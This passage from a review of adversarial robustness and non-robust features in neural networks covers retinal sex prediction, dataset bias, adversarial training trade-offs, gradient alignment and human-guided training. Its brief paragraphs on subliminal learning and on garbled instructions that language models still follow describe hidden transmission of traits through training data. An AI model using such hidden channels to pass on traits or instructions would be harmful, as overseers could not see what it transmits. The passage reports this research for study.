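In the clinic's photographs, the network identified sex correctly for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit that provides our sharpest vision. *Insights into Systemic Disease through Retinal Imaging-Based Oculomics* reports that the shape of the fovea also appeared to be crucial for Poplin's network. These findings suggest where to look for the signal, but they don't show how male and female eyes differ.

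In an earlier study, *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari's group looked for differences that people could learn. They trained a network to identify sex and made heat maps of the regions that influenced its answers. The maps suggested differences, which the group tested by measuring other photographs. On average, male eyes had longer and more branched blood vessels and a darker area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. After the group taught ophthalmologists to look for these differences, the ophthalmologists' performance rose from chance to significantly above it.

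This comes close to the teaching experiment that nobody has yet done with relabelled images. It also shows that people can fail to recognize a visible pattern because they haven't learned it. Ophthalmologists could already see blood vessels, but they normally know a patient's sex, so they have little reason to learn how the vessels differ between the sexes.

The differences they learned may be only part of what the best networks use. The 2023 network trained on 3,306 photographs and reached an AUC of 0.73, while Poplin's trained on about 1.8 million and reached 0.97. The larger dataset may have let Poplin's network learn subtler patterns or combine more of them.

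Disease may add further differences between men's and women's eyes. Delavari and colleagues (2025) studied 2,967 photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes, from men and women matched for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. Their best network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.75. The heat maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer blood vessels in men. The group suggests that the disease may affect men and women differently, but heat maps show only which regions matter, and nobody has confirmed which features the network uses there.

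### Which collection did a picture come from?

In 2011, Torralba and Efros proposed a test called "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier identifies which collection an image came from. Liu and He repeated it in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) with newer, larger and more diverse collections. A network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images from three web collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp), compared with 33.3% for guessing. The patterns it had learned were also useful for other tasks, which would be surprising if it had only memorized its training images.

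*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) investigated how a network can tell which collection an image came from. The researchers transformed the images to keep only one kind of information, such as colour or outlines, and tested how well a network could still identify the collection. Some of the clues are ordinary content. For example, YFCC has many outdoor scenes and people, while DataComp has more objects on plain backgrounds. Anyone can see a plain background, but they would need to know how common such backgrounds are in each collection to use it as a clue.

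In this test, the label is the collection each picture came from, so traces of how people chose and processed the pictures help identify the right label. The same traces would be artifacts to someone identifying cats, as in Buckner's camera example.

The problem also occurs outside web photographs. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists studies that applied the same test to brain scans from 15 public datasets, to pictures of licence plates and to text.

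### Text that people cannot interpret

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) took its title from the 2019 paper and studied a similar question in language models. The researchers searched for text that looks garbled to people but that a model treats as equivalent to an ordinary instruction. They then took LIMA, a small set of instructions with good answers, replaced the instructions with garbled versions, and trained three models on the result. These models won 47% to 52% of comparisons with the same models trained on the original LIMA, so the two versions were about equally good for training.

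The researchers found that the models ignore irrelevant parts of a garbled string and infer the meaning of the rest from context. This suggests the strings contain fragments of ordinary language, much as Springer and colleagues proposed that many non-robust features are fragments of visible shapes. The win rates are harder to interpret because the answers were still in normal language, and the models may have learned a lot from the answers alone.

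Garbled instructions are the reverse of adversarial images. People can easily see that the text has been altered and cannot tell what it means, but the model responds almost as it did before the change.

Subliminal learning is a less exact parallel. In the original 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats too, although the numbers contained no reference to cats. They found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. The paper examined only models whose parameters are public, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning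 works.

As in the relabelling experiments, a student learns something that people do not see in the data. But the relabelled images taught a network to recognize real cats, whereas the number sequences carry information only about the teacher. Under the 2019 definition, such a pattern is useful for predicting what the teacher is like, but not for predicting anything about animals.

### Unrecognized but not necessarily fragile

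The cases differ in how stable the pattern is, where it comes from and how much of it people now understand.

| Pattern | How stable is it? | What does it reflect? | Do people recognize it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race in X-rays | Survives strong filtering and, less well, noise and blur | Probably both the body and the recording | A few contributing cues, but not enough to explain the scores |
| Sex in the retina | Carries over to another clinic with some loss | Probably the eye itself | Partly, after teaching |
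| Collection of origin | Carries over to new images | How people chose and processed the pictures | Partly, as differences in content |
| Garbled instructions | Useful for training several models | Probably fragments of ordinary instructions | Mostly not |
| Subliminal traits | Depends on the student and on how it is trained | The teacher model | No |

Stability in this table is a weaker property than robustness in the 2019 sense, because Gichoya and colleagues tested noise, blur and filters, not adversarial attacks. Some of the race signal may well be fragile, especially the part in faint, fine detail, because Mouton's group found useful non-robust features in every medical image dataset it tested.

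The coarse signal should be harder to remove. If an image of 320 by 320 pixels is shrunk to 4 by 4, each remaining value is roughly the average of 6,400 pixels. An attacker who can change each pixel by 2 brightness units can change that average by at most 2 units. If the average varies from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 25 units, then by Goh's formula the attack lowers the feature's usefulness by only 2/25, or 0.08. Whether the feature stays useful depends on how well it predicted race to begin with, and we know only that it did better than chance.

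Blood vessels in the retina are a clearer example. A change of 2 units per pixel cannot visibly lengthen a vessel or add a branch to it, so a careful measurement of vessel length would be a robust feature. Vessel length predicted sex, but ophthalmologists did not recognize the pattern until someone pointed it out. A network's estimate of vessel length could still be fragile if it relies on fine texture along the vessels, as Crawford and colleagues suggested for the texture of a cat's nose.

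## What does excluding non-robust features cost and gain?

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, discourages it from using patterns that a small change can reverse. The network usually becomes more accurate on attacked images but less accurate on ordinary photographs, because some of those patterns help predict the class. Whether accuracy also improves on images with ordinary changes, such as blur or fog, depends on the change.

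### Two measurements

Ilyas and colleagues studied the trade-off in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The examples in each class follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the two distributions have the same shape but opposite means. If the measurements are independent, the most accurate classifier multiplies each one by its mean divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation), adds up the results and uses the sign of the sum to choose the class.

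Suppose there are two measurements, A and B. A has a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. B has means of +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. B predicts the class better because its means are two standard deviations from zero, while A's are only one. The most accurate classifier gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0.1/0.05² = 40, and it is right 98.7% of the time.

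Suppose an attacker can move each point by an L2 distance of 0.2. Before the attack, the classifier's total for a positive example averages 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.24. The attacker moves the point almost entirely along B, which has the larger weight, and lowers the total by 0.2 × √(1² + 40²), or about 8. The average drops to −3, and accuracy falls to 9.0%. A classifier that uses only A is right 84.1% of the time without an attack and 78.8% with one.

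The attack works because the attacker's measure of distance does not match the spread of the data. A move of 0.2 counts the same to the attacker in any direction, but it is a fifth of a standard deviation along A and four standard deviations along B. Ilyas and colleagues proved that the vulnerability in their model comes exactly from this mismatch. For a given total variance, the vulnerability is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction, matching the attacker's measure.

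Robust training blends the two measures. In the solution that Ilyas and colleagues derived for small budgets, the classifier no longer uses a measurement's true variance, s², but

s²/2 + 1/λ + √(s²/λ + s⁴/4),

where λ is a positive number that shrinks as the budget grows. When λ is very large, the formula gives back s². As λ shrinks, the term 1/λ, which is the same for every measurement, matters more, so the classifier treats the directions more equally. With λ = 10, for example, A's variance rises only from 1 to 1.19, while B's rises from 0.0025 to 0.117. B's weight then falls from 40 times A's to about the same as A's.

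| Classifier | No attack | L2 change of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate weights | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Blended weights, λ = 10 | 86.4% | 79.3% |
| A alone | 84.1% | 78.8% |

The blended classifier keeps a little of B's information but loses most of the advantage of using B, even though nothing was wrong with that information. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe robust training as imposing a prior, a preference about which features to use that does not come from the data.

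The model may also explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to look more meaningful to people. The most accurate classifier's gradient, the direction that raises its total fastest, is about 83 degrees from the line joining the two class means. For the blended classifier, the angle is about 40 degrees, so following its gradient makes a point more like a typical member of the other class.

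Robustness does not always reduce accuracy, however. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a similar task on which many classifiers make no errors. Standard training finds a fragile one, whereas robust training finds one that is perfectly robust. In the example above, A alone is less accurate than A and B together, so discouraging the use of B lowers accuracy. If A alone had always identified the class, accuracy would not have fallen. How much accuracy real networks must lose therefore depends on how well robust features alone can identify what a photograph shows.

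### How much accuracy robust networks lose

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under another attack if it has found more errors. In April 2026, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, with 93.68% accuracy on unmodified images and 73.71% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. The network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 scores 87.14% and 44.04% on the same leaderboard, so both kinds of accuracy have improved.

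The network that Bunzel lists as most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under attack, is now second. RobustBench lists its best known robust accuracy as 73.10%, because a stronger attack found more errors.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report a leading result for ImageNet in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. The table compares these networks with standard ones, using Bunzel's figures for the last two columns and RobustBench for CIFAR-100.

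| Dataset and L∞ budget | Leading robust network, unmodified images | Same network, under attack | Best standard network, unmodified images | Average loss for the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 91.00% | 8.5 points |

The best standard networks often have different architectures from the robust ones, which accounts for part of the difference between them. The last column avoids this problem by including only robust networks whose exact architecture had a published standard accuracy that Bunzel could use. But it averages over networks from several years, so it reflects the field's history more than its best current methods.

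Bunzel also gives a larger average loss for CIFAR-100, 17.5 points, by using related architectures where no exact match was available. This is probably too high, because the implied standard accuracy for the top CIFAR-100 network in the comparison is 95.34%, the same accuracy Bunzel gives for the substitute architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier task.

The loss in accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist L2 changes of 0.5, the average loss for the same architecture is 4.0 points, about half the loss at the L∞ budget. The loss is larger on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes instead of ten. This suggests that fragile patterns matter more when a network must make finer distinctions, although CIFAR-100 also has fewer training images per class.

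### What scale and extra data have changed

The accuracy gap between robust and standard networks on ImageNet has narrowed. According to Bunzel, robust networks published in 2019 averaged 62.56% accuracy on unmodified images, 25 points below the best standard network of the time. Those published in 2024 averaged 77.35%, about 14 points below the best standard network.

Wang and colleagues trained a network that performed better than those in Bunzel's comparison, which did not include it. The best earlier network in their own comparison had 78.9% accuracy on unmodified images and 59.6% under attack. Theirs reached 83.9% and 71.0%, with about twelve times the computation. To save time, they trained mostly on small versions of the images with a two-step attack, then finished with larger images and a three-step attack. They estimate that training would otherwise have taken about 20 times as much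 computation.

More varied data helped even without longer training. When Wang and colleagues added a collection of about 13 million labelled images to ImageNet's 1.28 million, but kept the total number of training samples the same, accuracy on unmodified images rose from 74.8% to 75.8%. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 54.7% to 56.1%. Most of the overall improvement came from increasing network size, dataset size and training length together.

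These results imply that some of the accuracy loss comes from the difficulty of learning robust features from limited data. If the loss measured only the value of the excluded patterns, we would not expect more data to recover much of it, because adding training data does not change the patterns in the test photographs. The accuracy gap between a standard and a robust network is therefore an unreliable measure of how much information non-robust features carry. However, scale improves standard networks too, and Wang and colleagues did not report a standard network trained with the same data and computation. Their results show that robust networks have become more accurate, but not how much accuracy networks lose by being robust at that scale.

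Another approach combines the outputs of a standard network and a robust one. MixedNUTS, a system of this kind on the RobustBench leaderboard, reaches 95.19% accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images and 69.71% under attack. It is 1.5 points more accurate on unmodified images than the leading robust network and four points less accurate under attack. The leaderboard's reference standard network scores 94.78% on unmodified images and 0% under attack, so a system can benefit from a standard network without becoming equally vulnerable.

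Adversarial training is also expensive. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that attacking each training image in ten steps makes each update about nine times as costly as usual. Their record network used 300 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. To predict what more computation would achieve, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted a formula for the loss:

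L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and α and β set how quickly the loss falls as each grows. E is the loss that would remain with a network of unlimited size and unlimited data. The quality of the synthetic images affects both B and E.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar limit for people, because some attacked images no longer fit their original labels. They estimate that reaching this level with existing methods would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Better training methods could lower that figure, as they have for other results, so the estimate applies to scaling the 2024 methods rather than to robust networks in general.

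### Blur, noise and fog

The budgets in these comparisons limit how much an attacker can change an image, but most users of image classifiers will more often encounter poor cameras, compressed files and bad weather. Mouton and colleagues tested whether discouraging non-robust features also helps with such changes in medical images. As described earlier, their networks trained only on non-robust features did better than chance on all five of their image collections.

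They then trained standard and adversarially trained networks on the original images and tested both on MedMNIST-C, a version of the test images with artificial corruptions such as contrast changes, noise, blur and JPEG compression. The table shows balanced accuracy for PathMNIST (tissue images) and OctMNIST (retinal scans), the two collections with the most detailed figures.

| Collection | Training | Original test images | Corrupted test images |
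|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST | Standard | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the original images by 2 to 12 percentage points. On most of them, it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points. It also kept balanced accuracy between 57% and 74% under AutoAttack, while that of the standard networks fell almost to zero.

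Which network is more accurate overall depends on how many images are corrupted. On PathMNIST, the standard network is 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the adversarially trained one on original images, but 20.9 points less accurate on corrupted ones. The adversarially trained network would therefore be more accurate overall only if more than about 37% of the images were corrupted this badly. On OctMNIST, the threshold is about 24%. Neither network would be reliable on corrupted PathMNIST images, because both misclassify more than half of them.

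The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, the chest X-ray collection, where the adversarially trained network was not the best on corrupted images. The network trained only on non-robust features still performed well on those images, whereas on the other four collections such networks fell to only slightly above chance. Patterns that an attacker can easily reverse do not always fail under ordinary corruption, because blur and noise are not chosen to do the most harm.

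The study has several limitations, most of which Mouton and colleagues acknowledge. They used artificially corrupted images rather than images from other hospitals. They used only one type of convolutional network, on two-dimensional images of 32 by 32 pixels. They also did not train the standard networks on corrupted images, which is simpler than adversarial training and might have made them nearly as resistant as the adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training also changes more than which features a network uses, so the improvement on corrupted images cannot be credited entirely to removing non-robust features.

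An average over many corruptions can also hide the ones on which a robust network does worse. In 2019, Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced a network's accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%, and also reduced its accuracy on low-contrast images. The training had made the network more resistant to noise at middle and high frequencies, but fog mostly changes low-frequency patterns, which are the broad areas of light and dark in a picture.

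The two-measurement example shows how this can happen. Suppose fog removes the difference between the classes in A but leaves B unchanged. The most accurate original classifier, which relies mainly on B, is still right 96.3% of the time. The blended classifier is right 54.0% of the time, and the one that uses only A does no better than guessing. Each classifier fails when it loses the information in the measurement it mainly relies on, and robust training has only changed which measurement that is.

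Real fog is more complicated, but it too can change an image by far more than the attacker's budget while following a predictable pattern. Adversarial training prepares a network for small changes in the worst direction, which prepares it poorly for large changes in a particular direction. The results for fog and for medical images are therefore compatible. They show that resistance to attacks is not enough to predict how a network will handle a new camera or a change in the weather.

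### When only the robust network is right

The trade-off in average accuracy also does not show differences between individual photographs. *Natural Jammers*, published in October 2026, compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one (L2 budget of 1) on ImageNet's 50,000 unmodified validation images.

| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network right | 33,071 | 5,002 |
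| Standard network wrong | 2,140 | 9,787 |

The robust network misclassified 5,002 images that the standard network got right, but correctly classified 2,140 that the standard network got wrong. The difference of 2,862 images accounts for the 5.7-point gap in their accuracy. The paper calls the 2,140 images "jammed" and argues that non-robust features in them mislead the standard network. If so, excluding these features would help classify some images correctly even when nobody has attacked or corrupted them.

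The first test of this explanation removed fine detail from the images by filtering out high frequencies. The standard network misclassifies all the jammed images by definition, but it classified 31.8% of them correctly after filtering. On the 5,002 images that only the standard network had classified correctly, a stronger filter cut its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. On images that both networks had classified correctly, its accuracy was 85.1% after the milder filter. Fine detail therefore seems to help the standard network on some images and mislead it on others.

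The second test, called frequency grafting, moved the fine detail from a jammed image to another picture:

1. Split a jammed image into its low and high frequencies.
2. Do the same with an image that both networks classify correctly.
3. Combine the high frequencies of the jammed image with the low frequencies of the other image.
4. Check whether the standard network now gives the combined picture the wrong label it gave the jammed image.

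It did so only 0.17% of the time. When the researchers put a jammed image's two parts back together, the network gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, so the splitting did not cause the low rate. The paper concludes that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the right larger shapes.

The low figure may have a simpler explanation. Both networks had classified the receiving images correctly, so the images' broad shapes probably gave strong evidence for the right class. The fine detail may have pushed the network toward the wrong label without outweighing that evidence. Measuring the change in the network's score for the wrong label would be more informative than counting how often the label changed.

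The filtering test has a more serious problem. The researchers selected the images by whether the networks classified them correctly, so filtering could only raise accuracy from 0% or lower it from 100%. Many of the jammed images may be borderline cases, on which almost any small change can alter the answer. This would fit the standard network's average confidence, which was 51.7% in its wrong answers on these images and 66.1% on the images that it alone classified correctly.

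Cropping gives the same impression. After the researchers cropped 2% of each image from the edges and enlarged the rest to the original size, 738 of the 2,140 jammed images left the group and 873 others joined it. *Natural Jammers* interprets this as misleading features disappearing from some images and appearing in others. But we would also expect this if both networks were uncertain about many photographs and a small crop changed some of their answers.

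Disagreement between the two networks alone therefore does not show that non-robust features caused an error. Two standard networks trained from different random starting parameters would also disagree on some images, although neither had learned to avoid non-robust features. The paper reports no results for such a pair. It does compare groups of jammed images across architectures, and the images shared by two groups usually make up less than 15% of the two combined. Whether an image is jammed thus depends heavily on the networks used to define the group.

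The number of jammed images also does not grow with stronger adversarial training. As the training budget rose from 0.5 to 3, the number of images that only the standard ResNet-50 classified correctly rose from 3,803 to 8,463, while the number that only the robust one classified correctly fell from 2,317 to 1,807. This fall does not refute the explanation, because stronger training may free a network from some misleading patterns while also removing too much useful information. But it is not evidence that excluding more non-robust features corrects more mistakes on ordinary photographs.

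A better test would repeat the whole analysis with a second standard network in place of the robust one. If filtering then restored far fewer correct answers, that would mean the robust network had helped identify errors that depend on fine detail. If it restored about as many, the 31.8% would mostly reflect how the researchers selected the images.

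## Are robust features the ones people recognize?

Robust features partly overlap with the ones people recognize. Adversarial training brings a network's features closer to those people use, but a robust network can still depend heavily on backgrounds. It can also respond identically to a photograph of a dog and an image that looks like noise.

Tsipras and colleagues gave a reason to expect robust features to match the ones people recognize. People usually give an image the same label before and after a change within the attack budget. Adversarial training makes a network do the same, so the network should become more like human vision. This reasoning applies only to small changes to ordinary photographs, and it doesn't establish which robust features a network will use when several predict the class.

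### Gradients that look like objects

An input gradient has one value for each number in an image, which is the rate at which the network's output would change if that number rose slightly. PGD uses these values to find an attack. Researchers can also display them as a picture, often called a saliency map, with bright points where a small change would have a large effect.

A standard network's gradients usually look like noise when drawn as an image. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks match what people see in the image much better. Mouton and colleagues show the same contrast on a CT scan of a right kidney. The robust network's map concentrates on the anatomy around the kidney and hardly changes when the image is attacked, while the standard network's map looks almost like noise and changes markedly.

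Images made with a robust network, such as those in the robust set of Ilyas and colleagues, tend to look more meaningful. Tsipras and colleagues also report that robust networks can produce clean transitions from one class to another, much as image generators do.

Further evidence comes from style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. A program changes an image until the features a network computes from it match the first picture in content and the second in style. In a 2019 comment on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, Reiichiro Nakano showed that style transfer works better with a robust ResNet than with a standard one, although nobody had trained the robust network for the task. Two older networks, VGG and AlexNet, were a puzzle because they are good at style transfer but not much more robust than a standard ResNet.

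Engstrom and colleagues proposed that style transfer depends more on the robustness of individual layers than on the robustness of the network's final answer. For each layer, they divided the largest change an attacker could cause in its output by the typical distance between its outputs for two different images. By this measure, the first few layers of VGG and AlexNet, which style transfer uses, were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet. When they used one layer at a time, the more robust layers gave better results. They compared only a few networks and judged the pictures by eye, but the results suggest that robust features capture more of what people mean by style.

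### Why robust training changes the gradient

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offered a geometric explanation. Like Shamir and colleagues, they assume that photographs lie on a low-dimensional surface. The gradient at any photograph then has a part along the surface, which leads to other plausible photographs, and a part perpendicular to it, which leads away from them.

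Suppose the part of the gradient along the surface has length 3 and the perpendicular part has length 4. If someone adds a little random noise, equally strong in every direction, the average squared change in the network's output is proportional to 3² + 4² = 25. The perpendicular part contributes 16, or 64%. The off-surface share of the network's sensitivity to noise therefore equals the off-surface share of its squared gradient. A network that barely responds to off-surface noise must have a gradient that points along the surface, so the gradient should look like a plausible change to the photograph.

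Robust training penalizes sensitivity in every direction, but lowering the classification loss requires sensitivity in only some of them. To tell cats from dogs, the network has to respond to differences between photographs, which lie along the surface. It doesn't need to respond to changes that lead off the surface, so that sensitivity should disappear first.

Srinivas and colleagues found this pattern in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity off the surface fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. Past a certain point both fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. They also compared each gradient with a diffusion model's estimate of the direction that would make the image more typical. The two grew more alike up to an intermediate level of robustness and then less alike, so the most robust network doesn't have the most meaningful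 gradients. These scores come from an automatic measure of visual similarity, so they are only indirect evidence about human perception.

The theory also concerns the features that predict the label, which may differ from the ones people would use. Srinivas and colleagues call the part of an image that carries information about the class the signal, and the rest the distractor. If most ships in a dataset are on water, the water is part of the signal. They acknowledge that in a dataset with many varied classes, every part of the image may carry some information about the class, leaving no distractor. A robust network with a clean gradient could therefore be relying on the water to identify ships.

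### Robust networks and backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argued that adversarial training can make this problem worse. They distinguish core features, which determine the label, from spurious ones, which merely correlate with it. In their mathematical model, a weighted sum of the features predicts a number, and the attacker tries to make the squared error as large as possible. The average loss under attack is

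c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_*)²,

where σ² is the average squared error without an attack, θ is the list of weights, c₁ is about 0.80 and c₂ about 0.36. As in Goh's formula for linear features, ‖θ‖_* is the dual norm, which measures how far an attacker can move the sum. Adversarial training can lower this loss by reducing the dual norm, even if the new weights predict slightly less well without an attack.

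Suppose that the object and the background each supply one number, and that the two numbers are always equal in the training data. A network could put a weight of 1 on the object, or a weight of ½ on each. Both networks make the same predictions when there is no attack. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can shift the first network's prediction by ε, but the second's by only 0.71ε, because the budget has to be split between two features. Adversarial training therefore favors using the background as well as the object.

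An L∞ attacker can change both the object's number and the background's number by the full ε, so splitting the weight between them gives no protection. But if the background's number is always three times the object's, a weight of ⅓ on the background alone gives the same prediction as a weight of 1 on the object, and the attacker can shift that prediction by only ε/3 instead of ε.

To test this on photographs, Moayeri and colleagues used two standard ResNets and 20 adversarially trained ones, half trained with L2 attacks and half with L∞ attacks. On ImageNet-9, they compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. On Waterbirds, they compared accuracy on birds against their usual background with accuracy on land birds on water and water birds on land. The table shows how many robust networks lost more accuracy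 than the standard network when the background no longer fit.

| Test | L2 training | L∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

As the model predicts, L2 training had the more consistent effect. In one of the largest differences on ImageNet-9, an L2-trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while a standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places, robust networks also did worse than their ordinary accuracy would suggest. On images with blur, noise and similar corruptions, which leave the usual backgrounds in place, their accuracy stayed roughly in proportion to their ordinary accuracy.

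The differences in these comparisons may come from accuracy rather than robustness. Robust networks are usually less accurate, and any network that is worse at recognizing objects may rely more on their surroundings. With only two standard networks, the researchers couldn't compare robust and standard networks of equal accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate experiment by changing the data. They slightly raised the red values in most images from five CIFAR-10 classes and the green values in most images from the other five. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate a standard network was under attack, as long as the test images kept the tint. A spurious feature can therefore make a network more robust.

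People can easily recognize water or grass, so these results show only that robust features may be irrelevant to the label, not that they are unrecognizable.

### Images that only the network recognizes

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested recognition directly in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They changed random noise until a chosen layer of a network responded to it almost exactly as it did to a particular photograph, and they call the result a model metamer. The procedure resembles the one used to make the robust set, except that it always starts from noise and can use any layer. People then assigned each image to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

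With standard networks, people recognized images made from early layers but did little better than chance on those from the last layers. The networks still gave these images the same class as the original photographs. Results were similar for self-supervised networks and for networks trained to rely less on texture.

For every network tested, adversarial training made the images easier for people to recognize, while training with random noise of the same size did not. People still recognized images from the late layers less well than ordinary photographs. Similarly, networks trained to recognize spoken words classified noise-like clips as words, and adversarial training usually reduced the problem without removing it.

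More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognizable images. Across 26 standard and robust vision networks, robustness and recognizability were clearly correlated (0.73), but mostly because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant, though with so few networks, a moderate relationship remains possible. Feather and colleagues also found that two modified AlexNets were about equally robust, but one produced much more recognizable images than the other.

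A network can be robust and still fail the metamer test. Robustness requires that a network's output stay the same when an image changes too little to matter to people, whereas the test requires that images the network treats as equivalent also belong to the same class for people. For example, a network that labels every mostly yellow image "banana" is robust, because small changes to the pixels will rarely alter its output, but it will also label a plain yellow square "banana". Adversarial training controls how a network responds close to its training images, while a metamer can be far from any photograph.

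Other networks also mostly failed to recognize the late-layer images of a standard ResNet-50. People generally recognized the same images that other networks did. Much of the mismatch with people therefore seems to come from peculiarities of each network, and adversarial training removes some of them.

### Telling a network where to look

If robustness doesn't guarantee human-like features, people could instead tell a network directly what to use. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by penalizing the input gradient. Someone marks the parts of each training image that should not matter, and the training program minimizes

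−Σ y(n,k) log p(n,k) + λ₁ Σ [A(n,d) · ∂/∂x(n,d) Σₖ log p(n,k)]² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ².

The first term is the usual classification loss. For image n and class k, y(n,k) is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and p(n,k) is the network's probability for that class. The last term keeps the parameters small. The middle term contains the annotation mask, A(n,d), which is 1 if value d of image n should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Wherever the mask is 1, training pushes the gradient toward zero. A mask of all zeros has no effect, and a mask of all ones discourages sensitivity to every value.

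The researchers chose to shrink gradients in irrelevant places because they couldn't know how large the gradients should be in relevant ones. An important pixel can have a small gradient when the image is far from the network's decision boundary.

They tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test images. With a mask over the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same network's accuracy on normal digits. In a simpler artificial task with two possible rules, masks on 50 training images, 0.2% of the total, were enough to make the network switch rules, as long as every training step included some of them.

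The method works well when the unwanted feature occupies its own part of the image, but non-robust features often share pixels with features people use. For two neighbouring pixels a and b on a cat's nose, the sum a + b measures the brightness of the spot, and the difference a − b measures fine contrast within it. The gradients of these two features are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their squared entries are the same, so every mask penalizes the two features equally. A mask can restrict the network to the nose, but it can't make the network use the nose's shape instead of a faint texture there. Ross and colleagues mention the related difficulty of specifying a mask when single input values, such as pixels, mean nothing to the person drawing it.

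### Learning from human importance maps

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes where people look from how they use what they see there. Its main data were importance maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures, collected through ClickMe, a game in which a person uncovers the parts of a picture that seem most important while a network tries to name the object.

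They compared these maps with the input gradients of 84 networks, on a scale where 100% is the agreement between two groups of people. The best network reached only 38%, even though 13 of the 84 were trained to resist noise or adversarial attacks. Half of the networks matched people no better than a single average map, which mostly reflects people's tendency to choose the middle of the picture. So robust training alone had not made any of these networks rely on the same parts of a picture as people do.

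Fel and colleagues then added a term to the loss that penalizes differences between a network's gradient map and the human map. The term rescales both maps so that only the relative importance of each region counts, keeps the regions of above-average importance, and compares them at several levels of detail. For a vision transformer, agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%. The other three networks also became more accurate, though one improved only slightly.

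Unlike adversarial training, this method did not reduce accuracy. One likely reason is that the maps add information about where useful patterns are. The network can also still use non-robust features inside the regions people chose.

To test how people and networks use those regions, the researchers showed 199 people pictures with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible. Participants had about half a second to decide whether each picture showed an animal. With more pixels visible, the retrained transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, although the new loss did not require this. This is some evidence of a more human-like strategy, but two observers can improve at the same rate while using different details of the same pixels.

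According to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), networks trained this way also respond to adversarial attacks more like people do, and their activity better matches that of a brain area involved in recognizing objects. So robustness and similarity to human perception may each increase the other. Srinivas and colleagues cite similar evidence from Ganz and colleagues, who made networks more robust by training them to have gradients that look meaningful.

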